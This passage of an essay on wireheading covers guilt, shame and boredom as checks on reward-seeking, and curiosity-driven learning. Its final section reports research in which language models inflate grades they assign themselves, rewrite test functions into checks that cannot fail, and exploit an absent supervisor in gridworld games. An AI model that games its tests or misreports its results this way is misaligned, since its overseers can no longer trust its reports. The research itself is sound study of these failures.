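| Non-social guilt | Non-social guilt | 25 | 25 |
| Social guilt | Social guilt | 24.9 | 24.9 |

The agent with non-social guilt loses 2 points to guilt after the first round and then cooperates nine times with a partner that never cooperates. The agent with social guilt detects that its partner feels no guilt, so it keeps defecting and loses only the points deducted for observing its partner. When two guilty agents meet, they both defect once, feel guilty, and then earn 3 points in each of the remaining nine rounds.

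Cimpeanu and colleagues worked out when one strategy is favoured over another, meaning that in a large population a single newcomer with the first strategy is more likely to take over from the second than the reverse. For 10 rounds, social guilt that changes behaviour is favoured over guiltless defection if

γ + 11γₛ < 9(b − c).

With the numbers above, this is 3.1 < 27, so the condition holds easily. Guilt also has to be strong enough. An agent that feels guilty but carries on defecting pays γ every round, whereas one that reforms pays c. Social guilt with reform is favoured over non-social guilt without reform only if

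9γ − γₛ > 9c,

which here means that γ must be above about 1.01. Weak guilt adds a cost without changing anyone's conduct, as it did for the ten-step agent.

The outcome also depends on who meets whom. In each simulation, agent A compares its score f_A with the score f_B of another agent, and copies that agent's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(f_A − f_B)).

If the other agent scored 1 point more, the probability is about 73%. In a population of 100 where everyone meets everyone, social guilt did best when it took away about as many points as cooperating did, and tracking others' feelings took away few. Non-social guilt did not spread, because guiltless defectors exploited the agents that felt it. Very strong guilt also failed. Agents that always cooperated without guilt lost no points to it, so they replaced the guilty agents, and defectors then exploited these cooperators.

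Cimpeanu and colleagues next placed 900 agents on a grid, where each met only its four neighbours. With b = 2 and little or no cost for tracking others' feelings, social guilt dominated when γ was between about 1 and 8. In a network of 1,000 agents, a few of which had very many connections, even non-social guilt became common when b = 4. Agents copy their neighbours, so similar agents form clusters. Inside a cluster, guilty agents mostly meet others that cooperate, and defectors find fewer of them to exploit. The clusters also protect cooperators that feel no guilt. These dominated the grid over a wide range of costs when b = 4, so some of the cooperation on networks doesn't depend on guilt.

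Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that designers could build guilt into artificial agents to make them cooperate. Their model supports this for groups of agents that can't avoid the guilt penalty. But guilt in the model is only a deduction from a score and a rule for changing behaviour, so a designer could get the same result from an automatic fine. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, which uses games to model guilt and apology, acknowledges that such games can't represent an agent's emotional state. The games can show which behaviour is advantageous, and researchers then infer that selection would favour an emotion that causes this behaviour in people.

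The model also leaves out what a wireheading agent would do. None of the six strategies can set γ to zero or fake guilt. If an agent in the example above could fake guilt and keep defecting, it would earn 36 points instead of 24.9 against a partner with social guilt, and the partner would lose 11.1. In addition, guilt in the game always follows harm to a partner, but an agent that tampers alone with its own reward may have no partner to harm.

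*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), an earlier version of the work, concludes that an agent whose partner defects without guilt should either feel no guilt or be able to get rid of it without penalty. This rule protects agents from exploitation, but it would be a poor safeguard against a popular pleasure device, because once most people neglected each other without remorse, nobody would have reason to feel guilty.

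### Guilt, shame and drug problems

Drug use gives a better idea of how these emotions work when a reward is immediate and strong. Dearing, Stuewig and Tangney (2005), in *On the importance of distinguishing shame from guilt*, compared two samples of American college students, of 235 and 249 people, with 332 jail inmates. They measured how readily each person tends to feel guilt and shame. People more prone to shame generally had more problems with alcohol and drugs, while people more prone to guilt had fewer problems or about as many. According to Weaver (2005), in *Shame, Not Guilt, Related to Substance-Abuse Problems*, the students were mostly women of about 20 and the inmates were mostly men, with an average age of 31, so the pattern for shame is not confined to one kind of person.

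Hequembourg and Dearing (2013), in *Exploring shame, guilt, and risky substance use*, found associations in the same directions among 389 gay, lesbian and bisexual adults. *Shame and guilt proneness* cites two studies from the 1990s in which people seeking treatment for addiction were more prone to shame, and less prone to guilt, than people without such problems. Gambling is a useful comparison because it involves no drug. Yi (2022) studied 284 recent gambling losses. Gamblers prone to shame more often avoided facing the loss and gambled more to win the money back, while those prone to guilt did very little of either.

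A later meta-analysis seems to contradict these findings. The researchers' summary, published by Portland Psychotherapy, is titled *Shame and substance use are not related*. The results probably depend largely on whether a study measures problems or consumption. Shame correlates moderately with drug and alcohol problems but only weakly with how much people use. That is plausible, since someone who drinks with friends every weekend and never gets into trouble has little to be ashamed of. Dearing and colleagues measured problems, so they and the meta-analysis may both be right.

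Shame could also correlate with problems because the problems cause it. A person who loses a job through drinking has a new reason to feel worthless. Weaver quotes Dearing, who leaves open whether shame is a cause at all and points to the anger and difficult relationships that often accompany it. *The association between shame and substance use in young people*, a systematic review, found only six relevant articles and couldn't determine whether shame or substance use came first.

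Studies that follow people over time help to some extent. For *Nonverbal Displays of Shame Predict Relapse and Declining Health in Recovering Alcoholics* (2013), Daniel Randles and Jessica Tracy filmed 105 people talking about their past drinking. The participants were recruited from Alcoholics Anonymous meetings and had been sober for less than six and a half months. Observers then scored the shame in their body language. Those who displayed more shame were more likely to relapse over the next 3 to 11 months, drank more if they relapsed, and had a greater decline in health. *Time* magazine reported that each extra point on the shame scale was associated with 11 more drinks.

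The result held when Randles and Tracy allowed for the severity of alcohol dependence, health and personality. But only 46 of the 105 people took part in the follow-up, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Live Science's *Shame About Past Drinking Problem May Lead to Relapse* adds that people's own ratings of their shame did not predict relapse. They may have been hiding their shame, as the evolutionary account would lead us to expect. The observers may also have picked up something other than shame, such as a drinker's private suspicion that he would soon drink again.

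*The shame spiral of addiction* (2022) followed 110 men who had recently used methamphetamine, questioning them six times over 15 months. Men who began with more shame reduced their stimulant use more slowly. Guilt did not look protective, because it rose and fell with stimulant use. Shame had no significant relationship with drinking to intoxication. Men who used more of other drugs at the start lost their shame more slowly, but shame at the start did not predict later use of those drugs, so the drug use seems to have prolonged the shame.

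These men reported the guilt they felt at the time, whereas Dearing and colleagues measured how readily people feel guilt. Someone who easily feels guilty may avoid heavy drinking and so have little to feel guilty about, while someone who feels very guilty today may have been drinking last night. A tendency towards guilt can therefore go with fewer problems even though current guilt goes with more. The evidence is still thin, and *Guilt and shame and its relation to oxytocin*, a 2025 paper on patients with depression or alcohol addiction, describes the research on alcohol as sparse and inconsistent.

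### How an emotion can make tampering more attractive

An emotion deters tampering only if the agent recognises the act as tampering, expects the feeling to outweigh the gain, and can't use the tampering to escape the feeling. In drug use, all three conditions can fail.

*The evolution of shame and guilt* points out that a person has to see something as wrong before feeling guilty or ashamed of it. One drink or one more hour with a device rarely looks like a betrayal of anyone. The harm builds up over many evenings, and no single one seems to have caused it.

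Guilt may also be weak at the time of the decision. Guilt about drinking is often strongest the next morning, when the drinker is sober and can see what happened. Wireheading that never wore off would leave no sober period for regret, so studies of drug users probably overstate how well guilt would work against it.

Worse, the drug may relieve the shame. Weaver reports the suggestion that people prone to shame use alcohol and other drugs to cope with it. If so, shame gives them a reason to take the next dose.

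Suppose the risk of punishment has reduced the value of tampering in the ten-step example from 80 to 5. Honest work is worth 10, so the agent refuses to tamper. Now suppose it has tampered once before and still feels ashamed, which subtracts 1 point per step, and that tampering again would numb the shame. Ten steps of honest work are now worth 10 − 10 = 0. If the agent tampers, it feels the shame only during the two-step break-in, so tampering is worth 5 − 2 = 3 and the agent tampers again.

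Guilt of the same strength is less dangerous if the agent can relieve it honestly. If making amends takes one step, the agent earns nothing and feels guilty for that step, then works for nine. Honest work is worth 9 − 1 = 8, so the agent refuses to tamper. Shame is harder to relieve by making amends. Sznycer points out that a person who apologises to a friend may satisfy the friend but still has to face everyone else who heard about the offence.

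People can also escape shame by blaming someone else. *Two Faces of Shame* followed 476 jail inmates after their release. Those prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the first year. Those prone to shame tended to blame others for their troubles, and people who did so tended to reoffend more. But among people who didn't shift the blame, shame seemed to reduce reoffending, mainly by making them want to hide.

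The wish to hide might keep a former prisoner away from places and people that lead to trouble. It would usually have the opposite effect on the user of a pleasure device, who would hide from the people who might take the device away. Portenoy's patient could ask her family for help only because they knew about the stimulator.

### People who refuse drugs or stop

Guilt seems to help some people, and it may help well before they are tempted. The 2025 paper on oxytocin describes research by Treeby in which people prone to guilt used more strategies to avoid drinking, whereas proneness to shame made no difference. Setting a limit before going out is the kind of precommitment that worked for Ainslie's pigeons. A person needs only enough guilt to set the limit, which may still hold after a few drinks have dulled the guilt.

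Tangney, Stuewig and colleagues (2011) also concluded in *Assessing Jail Inmates' Proneness to Shame and Guilt* that guilt-proneness appears to protect against crime, based on a sample of 550 inmates held on serious charges. Tangney and Stuewig had worked on the 2005 study too, so this support is not fully independent. People prone to guilt may also differ in other ways that keep them out of trouble, such as having closer families or more self-control. None of these studies randomly assigned some people to feel more guilt, so they can't separate the effect of guilt from the effects of whatever goes with it.

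Duty to a family best fits the evolutionary account. A pregnant smoker who quits for the baby's sake knows whom her smoking would harm and has a strong reason to value the baby's welfare. She may also have a partner and a doctor who would disapprove if she smoked. But love for the child could make her refuse a cigarette without feeling bad about anything, so it is hard to tell how much of her quitting was due to guilt, shame or love.

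Social disapproval can also restrain people, at least while it lasts. The share of Japanese alcoholics who carried the protective ALDH2 variant grew over time, which suggests that some carriers had avoided alcoholism when people were less expected to drink. Shame sometimes also helps after a problem has begun, and may be associated with longer stays in treatment.

Guilt protects longest when it changes what a person values, as Sznycer argues it does. A father who missed his daughter's school play because he was drunk may care more about the next one, and turn down a drink that day because he wants to be there. But to feel that guilt, he had to love her already and be sober enough to notice that he had failed her.

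## Boredom

Someone who uses a pleasure device alone, with no family to neglect and no neighbours who mind, has little reason to feel guilt or shame. They might still get bored with it, since boredom doesn't depend on harming anyone or being judged. Boredom could therefore act as a safeguard where guilt and shame are weakest.

*Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders* (Gurrieri, Gambini and colleagues, 2026) describes boredom as an unpleasant state in which people want to do something meaningful but feel unable to. People with apathy, by contrast, have little motivation to do anything. Boredom also differs from satiation, which makes one reward less appealing, because boredom is a feeling that makes a person want to stop whatever they are doing.

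### What boredom signals

One explanation of boredom relies on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up by continuing an activity. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, argue that the mind can use its most demanding processes on only a few tasks at once, and that people feel the opportunity cost of using them as mental effort. *Inattention over time-on-task* extends this account to boredom, which signals that the opportunity cost is growing as the value of continuing a task generally falls with time and the value of the alternatives rises.

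If this is right, people should find an activity more boring when something better is in prospect. Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, tested this on 40 students, who spent 20 minutes choosing between two virtual slot machines. Ten knew they would watch an interesting video afterwards, and ten knew they would count the words in an article on mathematical typography. The students expecting the video rated the slot machines as more boring, although they couldn't start the video early. Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, describe a similar result. People sat with nothing to do but think, either in an empty room or in one with a half-finished Lego puzzle and other things they weren't allowed to touch. Those in the room with the puzzle were more bored.

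On this account, boredom would be a poor safeguard against a pleasure device. If the device is the most rewarding thing available, then time spent on work, friends and hobbies has a high opportunity cost, and boredom would drive people from them to the device.

A second explanation is that people get bored when they have nothing left to learn. In another experiment by Geana and colleagues, 25 students predicted numbers between 0 and 100. In some games the computer showed them each number in advance, in others the numbers clustered around an average that the students could learn, and in others the numbers were completely random. The students were most bored when they already knew the number and least bored when they could learn the average.

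Another 20 students could leave a game whenever they liked and earned a cash bonus for accurate predictions. The games that showed the answer paid the most but taught them nothing, and nobody played one to the end. Students gave up reward to leave these games, and stayed longest in the games they could learn from. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* reports that people also avoid the more monotonous of two options, and that the amount of information in the stimuli each person had seen helped predict their choices.

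A device that gives the same pleasure at every press resembles the games that showed the answer, so this kind of boredom could drive a user away even though nothing else gives as much pleasure. The two explanations disagree about such a device unless information counts as part of an activity's value. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) do count it in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, and propose that boredom signals the value of exploring the outside world, while mental fatigue signals the value of resting and processing what one already knows.

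Danckert and Elpidorou think that neither opportunity cost nor the search for novelty is enough to explain boredom. Family meals are familiar without being boring, and a lecture in a foreign language can be both new and boring. Tiredness also signals a rising opportunity cost, but it feels different. People who are easily bored often fail to do anything about it, even when they have alternatives. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that boredom arises when people are less engaged than they want and expect to be, or engaged in a different way. If so, a device could prevent boredom by making its user stop wanting to be engaged.

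### A reward that loses its pull

Tomasik argues that a simple learner tends to wirehead unless it has something like boredom or diminishing returns. Without them, it may keep using one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or dehydration.

Suppose a reward is worth 10 at first and loses 20% of its value with each use, while an alternative is always worth 5.

| Use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
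| Value of the reward | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.12 | 4.10 |
| Value of the alternative | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If a reward is worth 10 at first and loses 20% of its value with each use, an agent that can switch to an alternative worth 5 will use the reward four times before switching, because a fifth use would be worth only about 4.1. If the first use were worth 1,000, the agent would switch at the 25th use, so making the reward a hundred times stronger delays the switch by only 20 uses. A steady percentage decline therefore strongly limits how long an agent uses a reward.

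Boredom is much less effective at preventing tampering than at ending it. In the ten-step example, tampering brings 10 points at each of the last eight steps. If those rewards fell by 20% a step, they would total 41.6 instead of 80, still far more than the 10 points from honest work. In a longer run, the agent would return to work after 11 tampered steps, when another would earn less than the 1 point from a step of honest work.

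Honest work can also become boring. If its value falls at the same rate, ten steps of it are worth only 4.5. Tampering is then worth more than nine times as much as working, compared with eight times without boredom. For boredom to favour honest work, tampered reward would have to lose value faster than honest reward, and the agent would need some way to tell the two apart.

The reward may also recover when the agent does something else. Suppose that in the example with the alternative worth 5, the reward grows by 25%, up to a maximum of 10, at every step the agent doesn't use it. After four uses the agent takes the alternative once, and the reward rises from 4.10 back to 5.12. The agent then uses the reward again, gets bored again, and keeps alternating between the two, spending half its time on each.

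### Three ways round boredom

Direct stimulation might not become less rewarding at all. *Wireheading Done Right* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2016), an essay in favour of some forms of wireheading, claims that electrodes bypass the mechanism that produces tolerance to drugs, so the pleasure does not fade. Olds's experiments on rats showed that this is true of only some electrode sites at most, such as those in the hypothalamus.

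Even within the hypothalamus, sites differ. Fulton, Woodside and Shizgal (2000), in *Modulation of Brain Reward Circuitry by Leptin*, studied leptin, a hormone from fat cells that reduces appetite, in rats. At five sites, prolonged food restriction made stimulation more rewarding, and leptin made it less rewarding. At neighbouring sites, food restriction made no difference, and leptin increased the reward in three cases out of four. The body's signals about its energy stores can therefore weaken some electrical rewards, but someone placing an electrode could choose a site where they don't.

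These experiments measure how hard a rat works for the current, which is weak evidence about whether the pleasure lasts, since a rat can keep wanting the current after it stops enjoying it. The woman with the thalamic electrode tampered with her stimulator to make it stronger. The effect may have been wearing off, or she may have wanted more.

An agent can also avoid boredom by varying its rewards, even if every reward fades with use. Suppose it has two artificial rewards, each initially worth 10, that lose 20% of their value when used and regain 25% when left alone. The first falls to 8 when the agent uses it, then recovers to 10 while the agent uses the second. By alternating, the agent gets 10 at every step and never has a reason to take the alternative worth 5.

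Gómez-Emilsson proposes something like this for people. He accepts that any one kind of euphoria causes trouble, and imagines redesigned people who are energetic in the morning, creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and deeply relaxed at night. Each state would make the next easier to reach, so nobody would get stuck in one. He offers no evidence that anyone could rebuild a brain this way, but the arithmetic works with only two rewards, as long as each recovers while the other is in use.

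An agent could also disable its boredom. Suppose the agent with one fading reward has used it four times and has 20 steps left. Taking the alternative for the rest of the run would earn it a total reward of 100. If it could restore the fading reward to 10 and keep it there, it would earn 200, so it would give up any amount of reward below 100 to do this.

Some drugs seem to have a similar effect. Gómez-Emilsson writes that people on methamphetamine binges often repeat one pleasant activity for tens of hours. In the early 1970s the Swedish psychiatrist Gösta Rylander described amphetamine users who sorted or dismantled objects for hours to no purpose, a behavior he called "punding". Boredom evidently depends on brain chemistry that a drug can change, so a wireheading device might remove boredom as a side effect.

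### Curiosity and the noisy television

Programs can have a counterpart of boredom. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving a program an internal reward for learning. The program predicts what it will observe and then checks how wrong it was. In one version, its reward is its learning progress, the amount by which its predictions improve:

learning progress = prediction error before − prediction error after

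As Geana and colleagues explain, Schmidhuber's theory treats a situation as boring when the program's errors stay close to zero, because it has already learned the situation, or when they stay high, because the situation is too random to learn.

A simpler design rewards the program for the prediction error itself, so it seeks out whatever surprises it. These invented figures illustrate how the two designs favour different activities.

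| Activity | Prediction error on four tries | Reward for error, fourth try | Reward for progress, fourth try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a blank wall | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning a game | 40, 30, 22, 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Watching random pictures | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 0 |

A program rewarded for its prediction errors chooses the random pictures and keeps watching them. Researchers call this the noisy television problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) demonstrated it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They trained agents on prediction error in 54 simulated environments, and curiosity alone often produced good play. Losing a life sends the player back to the familiar start of the game, which is boring, so the agents learned to survive. When curious agents played both sides of a version of Pong, they prolonged the rallies instead of trying to win, and the rallies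 eventually became long enough to break the software running the game.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the picture at random. Agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly when the television was there. The agent's sensors and reward function worked as designed, so this is reward hacking rather than tampering. The result is still similar to wireheading, because the agent gets a reward meant for learning without learning anything.

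Burda, Edwards and colleagues proposed a remedy later that year in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. A fixed network with random settings turns each observation into a set of numbers, a second network learns to predict those numbers, and the agent is rewarded for the second network's error. The same observation always gives the same numbers, so the error falls as the observation becomes familiar, even if what comes next is unpredictable. With this reward, agents beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which points are rare. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next screen got stuck going back and forth between two rooms, because the game sometimes repeated the agent's last move at random and the agent could never be sure which room it would end up in.

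Other researchers have tried to separate prediction errors caused by ignorance from those caused by chance. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained several predictors and rewarded the agent when their predictions differed. With enough experience of pure noise, all the predictors settle on the same average guess, so the reward disappears. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) had the program estimate how much of its error was due to chance and subtracted that part from the reward. Both methods depend on the accuracy of their estimates. A television that never showed the same picture twice could also keep the random-network reward high for a long time.

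People may be slightly drawn to noise too. The students who predicted numbers were less bored by the random games than by the games that showed them the answer, though they could learn nothing useful from either. Some may have taken a while to realise the numbers were random.

A reward for progress in prediction protects against the most monotonous kind of wireheading. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent used its delusion box to feed itself a perfectly predictable signal. Danckert and Elpidorou discuss the same problem in theories of the brain, where animals that acted only to reduce their prediction errors might be expected to sit in a dark room. An agent that gets bored when its predictions stop improving would leave the room and soon tire of a box with a constant output.

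But an agent can also fake progress. It could erase what it has learned and learn it again. If its error falls from 40 to 0 each time, and only improvements count, it earns 40 in every cycle. A designer can prevent this by counting lost knowledge as negative progress. Writing e₀ for the first error and e_T for the last, the total is then

(e₀ − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + … + (e_{T−1} − e_T) = e₀ − e_T,

so a full cycle of forgetting and relearning earns nothing. This repair fails if the agent can hide the erasure from the part of the program that keeps score. It also fails if the agent can supply itself with an endless series of new puzzles. The ideal knowledge-seeking agent would gain nothing from puzzles of its own making, but a real program can write a puzzle generator without knowing the answers, and could keep learning from it indefinitely while ignoring the world.

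### Boredom as a reason to seek stimulation

Boredom can also make artificial stimulation more attractive. In the best-known study, *Just think: The challenges of the disengaged mind*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) left people alone for 15 minutes with only their thoughts and a button that gave an electric shock. All had felt the shock beforehand, and the main results cover those who had said they would pay to avoid feeling it again. Of these, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once, and one man did so 190 times.

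Some participants may have been curious rather than bored, and most gave themselves only a few shocks. But Danckert and Elpidorou report that in later studies people shocked themselves more often when made to feel bored than when made to feel sad, so unpleasant feelings in general don't explain the result. If boredom can lead people to choose a painful shock, it could presumably make a pleasant one harder to resist.

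Studies of drug use point in the same direction, but less clearly. *Boredom in a Time of Uncertainty*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, found correlations of 0.32 to 0.42 between recent boredom and the use of alcohol, cannabis and other drugs, which means boredom statistically accounted for about 10% to 18% of the differences in use between people. Boredom correlated more weakly, at 0.18 to 0.21, with people's reports of using more than before. These correlations don't show whether boredom caused the drug use, drug use caused the boredom, or a third factor, such as losing a job, caused both.

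*Using Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA) to Explore the Associations Between Boredom and Alcohol Use* (Baumgardner, 2025), a master's thesis, came closer to showing whether boredom or drinking comes first. For two weeks, 160 students with risky drinking habits reported their feelings and their drinking when prompted by phone four times a day. When a student was more bored than usual, they were slightly less likely to be drinking at the next prompt. Higher average boredom went with more drinking overall only among students who found less meaning than average in what they were doing. Perhaps students are most bored in class or while studying, when they can't easily drink, and do most of their drinking at parties. A wireheading device they could use at any moment would remove that obstacle.

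The pattern for technology is more consistent. *Connected by Boredom*, a systematic review, found that people who are easily bored tend to have more trouble controlling their internet use. In one reviewed study, easily bored teenagers used technology more often, while the others spent more of their free time on sports and reading. However, Gurrieri and colleagues warn that proneness to boredom overlaps considerably with depression, impulsivity and poor attention, and that researchers have mostly tried to separate them with questionnaires given only once. Depression, impulsivity or poor attention could each explain part of the link.

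The teenagers who took up sports and those who went online may have been escaping the same feeling. Boredom makes people want to stop what they are doing, but what they do next depends largely on what is available and what they already care about.

### Boredom as a value

The discussion so far has treated boredom as a way to find better rewards or learn more. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human boredom is more than this, and that an artificial mind need not share it (*In Praise of Boredom*, 2009). An agent that explores only to find the best option has no reason to keep exploring once it is confident that it has found that option.

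A standard formula for exploration, which Agrawal and colleagues use as an example, illustrates his point. The agent adds a bonus to the average reward of each option and picks the option with the highest total:

bonus = √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Here n is the number of choices the agent has made so far, and nᵢ is the number of times it has chosen option i. The bonus for a neglected option grows slowly, much as boredom with the usual choice might. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0.5. The agent picks the lower-reward option about 14 times in its first 100 choices, about 60 times in its first 10,000 and about 110 times in its first million. It never completely stops exploring, but by then it picks the higher-reward option more than 99.9% of the time. If the higher-reward option is a wireheading device, exploration has only helped the agent find it.

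*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a mind with nearly every human value except boredom. Such a mind might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Most people would consider that a terrible waste, even if each repetition were as good as the first, so they seem to value variety for its own sake. Evolution may have produced this preference because exploring was useful, but people now have it even when exploring isn't useful. A designer who wanted an artificial mind to share this preference would have to build it in or hope that training produced it.

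A present-goal agent that values novelty for itself would refuse to switch off its boredom, because it can foresee the monotony that would follow. It would also reject a device that offered one unchanging pleasure.

An agent that seeks novelty might still accept a device that offered endless variety, depending on what counts as novelty for it. If it wants experiences that feel new, it can have a delusion box play a different story every day, or erase its memory each night and enjoy the same story again. If it wants to discover things about the real world, neither will satisfy it. In that case it refuses because its goal concerns the world, and a goal about clean floors or healthy children would give the same protection without a desire for novelty.

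Valuing novelty also has drawbacks. Danckert and Elpidorou expect that robots capable of boredom would be less efficient workers but more independent learners. A cleaning robot that got bored might never cover its sensor with a cloth, since a blank reading offers nothing new, but it might also leave a room half cleaned because it had cleaned the same room many times before.

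## Reward tampering in trained AI systems

Researchers can now observe trained AI systems tampering with the tests that score them. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. Developers often train these models further by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding code that passes a set of tests. The tests are part of the reward channel, and a model that can edit files may be able to edit the tests too.

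### What would count as evidence

To show that a system tampers because it seeks reward, researchers need to establish that it can access its reward channel, that it interferes with the channel instead of exploiting a badly chosen reward, and that it does so for the sake of the reward.

Researchers can control what a system can reach and record what it changes, so they can usually tell whether it had access to its reward or feedback and whether it interfered. Some interference is accidental, though. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated world for studying tampering. They say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep its feedback working. They recommend comparing each agent's interference and performance with those of a baseline agent.

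Motive is much harder to establish, because reward can shape a system's behaviour without giving it any interest in reward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's review *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI. A model that scored text during training gave higher marks to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models being trained learned to mention them, and newer models picked up the habit when OpenAI trained them on some of that text. A model could acquire this habit without knowing that any reward existed.

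Most of the studies below used neither of the motive tests described earlier, which were offering the system an unfamiliar way to tamper and credibly telling it that it would earn no reward.

### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let two language models choose their own reward. The models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, are small by current standards. They had three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The score for a summary depended on how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary.

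There were three training conditions:

- Control: the model answers, and its reward is the external score for the answer.
- Honest: the model also grades its own answer from 0 to 1, but its reward is still the external score.
- Selfgrade: the model grades its answer in the same way, and the grade is its reward.

Each run lasted 500 rounds and reused 100 examples. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same grading prompts, so a difference between them should come from control over the reward rather than from grading itself.

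On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Under Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. The models overrated their summaries even when they gained nothing by it, and control over the reward added about 0.37. For film reviews, which have clearer right answers, inflation was only about 0.20 under Selfgrade and near zero or negative under Honest.

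Africa and Ting also prove that an agent in this position should always inflate its grade. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, honest work earns at most 0.2 per step, and an action that earns 1 is always available. Each step of honest work then loses the agent at least 0.8, however little it cares about the future. The ten-step agent had to give up two steps of reward to break into its memory, so a short enough horizon kept it honest. A model that sets its own grade doesn't have to give up any reward first, so a short horizon doesn't keep it honest.

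This is wireheading, since the models produce their reward signal directly, but it doesn't show that they wanted reward. The training method strengthens whatever came before an above-average reward, so a model that happened to give itself high grades would give them more often. Training also can't improve an answer that has no effect on the reward, which would explain the poor summaries. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right under Selfgrade while inflating its grades.

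Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough to stop more capable models from inflating their grades. A model that understood its situation might still inflate them to influence whether people trust it or deploy it.

### Models that can rewrite their tests

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied tampering that takes slightly more work. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. Code earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested this.

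Both models went through the same three stages across five random starts. During roughly the first 10 training steps, they often rewrote the tests but put in checks that their own code failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. By the end of training, Phi tampered in 99.9% of its attempts at new problems and Llama in 78.9%.

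The early rewrites, in the stage Wu and Tang call failed hacking, look more like ordinary test-writing in the wrong place. A model trying to cheat has no reason to write a test it can't pass. Training could then have favoured the versions that happened to pass, even if there was no plan to cheat at the start.

Whether the models returned to tampering depended on how much reward they got from solving problems honestly. With easier problems, Phi solved enough that it never went back to rewriting tests, but Llama solved fewer and did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training step. The lower they set the limit, the sooner both models returned to tampering.

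Deliberately giving a model access to see whether it will use it is an established method. Wu and Tang follow *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Carson Denison and colleagues studied reward tampering in language models. Wu and Tang cite it as evidence that hacking strategies can carry over to new prompts and new ways of scoring. They also cite Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) as evidence that reward hacking can lead to broader misbehaviour. If so, a model that learns to fake its test results may become untrustworthy in work that doesn't involve tests. Wu and Tang's own experiment adds a record of how tampering develops during training, but it covers only one kind.

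### Language models in the safety gridworlds

In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues published the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small games played on a grid. In five of them, the agent's observed reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designer wants. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao turned the games into text and gave them to four language models. The prompts contained the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, but did not explain the goal or the reward.

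One game, Tomato Watering, involves tampering. The agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket to make all of them look watered. Çağatan and Zhao report these averages over 100 games:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

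Three of the models saw more healthy tomatoes than there were, which is consistent with using the bucket. But a reward maximiser that understood the bucket should have got an observed reward much closer to the maximum of about 55 than 13. Nobody had told the models what earned reward, so they may have used the bucket without knowing what it did.

A model can also score well on safety by accident. In another game, a tile may shut the agent down, and a safe agent should not avoid or disable it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden measure, about the maximum. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile and, when it was shut down, concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

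Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the games. Tomato Watering was not among them, so this part concerns reward hacking rather than tampering. In Absent Supervisor, the agent is penalized for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, though the designer never wants the agent to take it. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. In Boat Race, the models stepped back and forth over one rewarded tile instead of completing laps, for an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Before training, the models did badly on both measures with no such gap between them, so training on the observed reward created the gap.

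Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to too little exploration. They say a language model understands the grid well enough to head straight for the nearest reward, so it never tries the safe route. They tested a method that gives credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, and a bonus for varied output. None of these solved the problem, although the exploration prompts delayed it.

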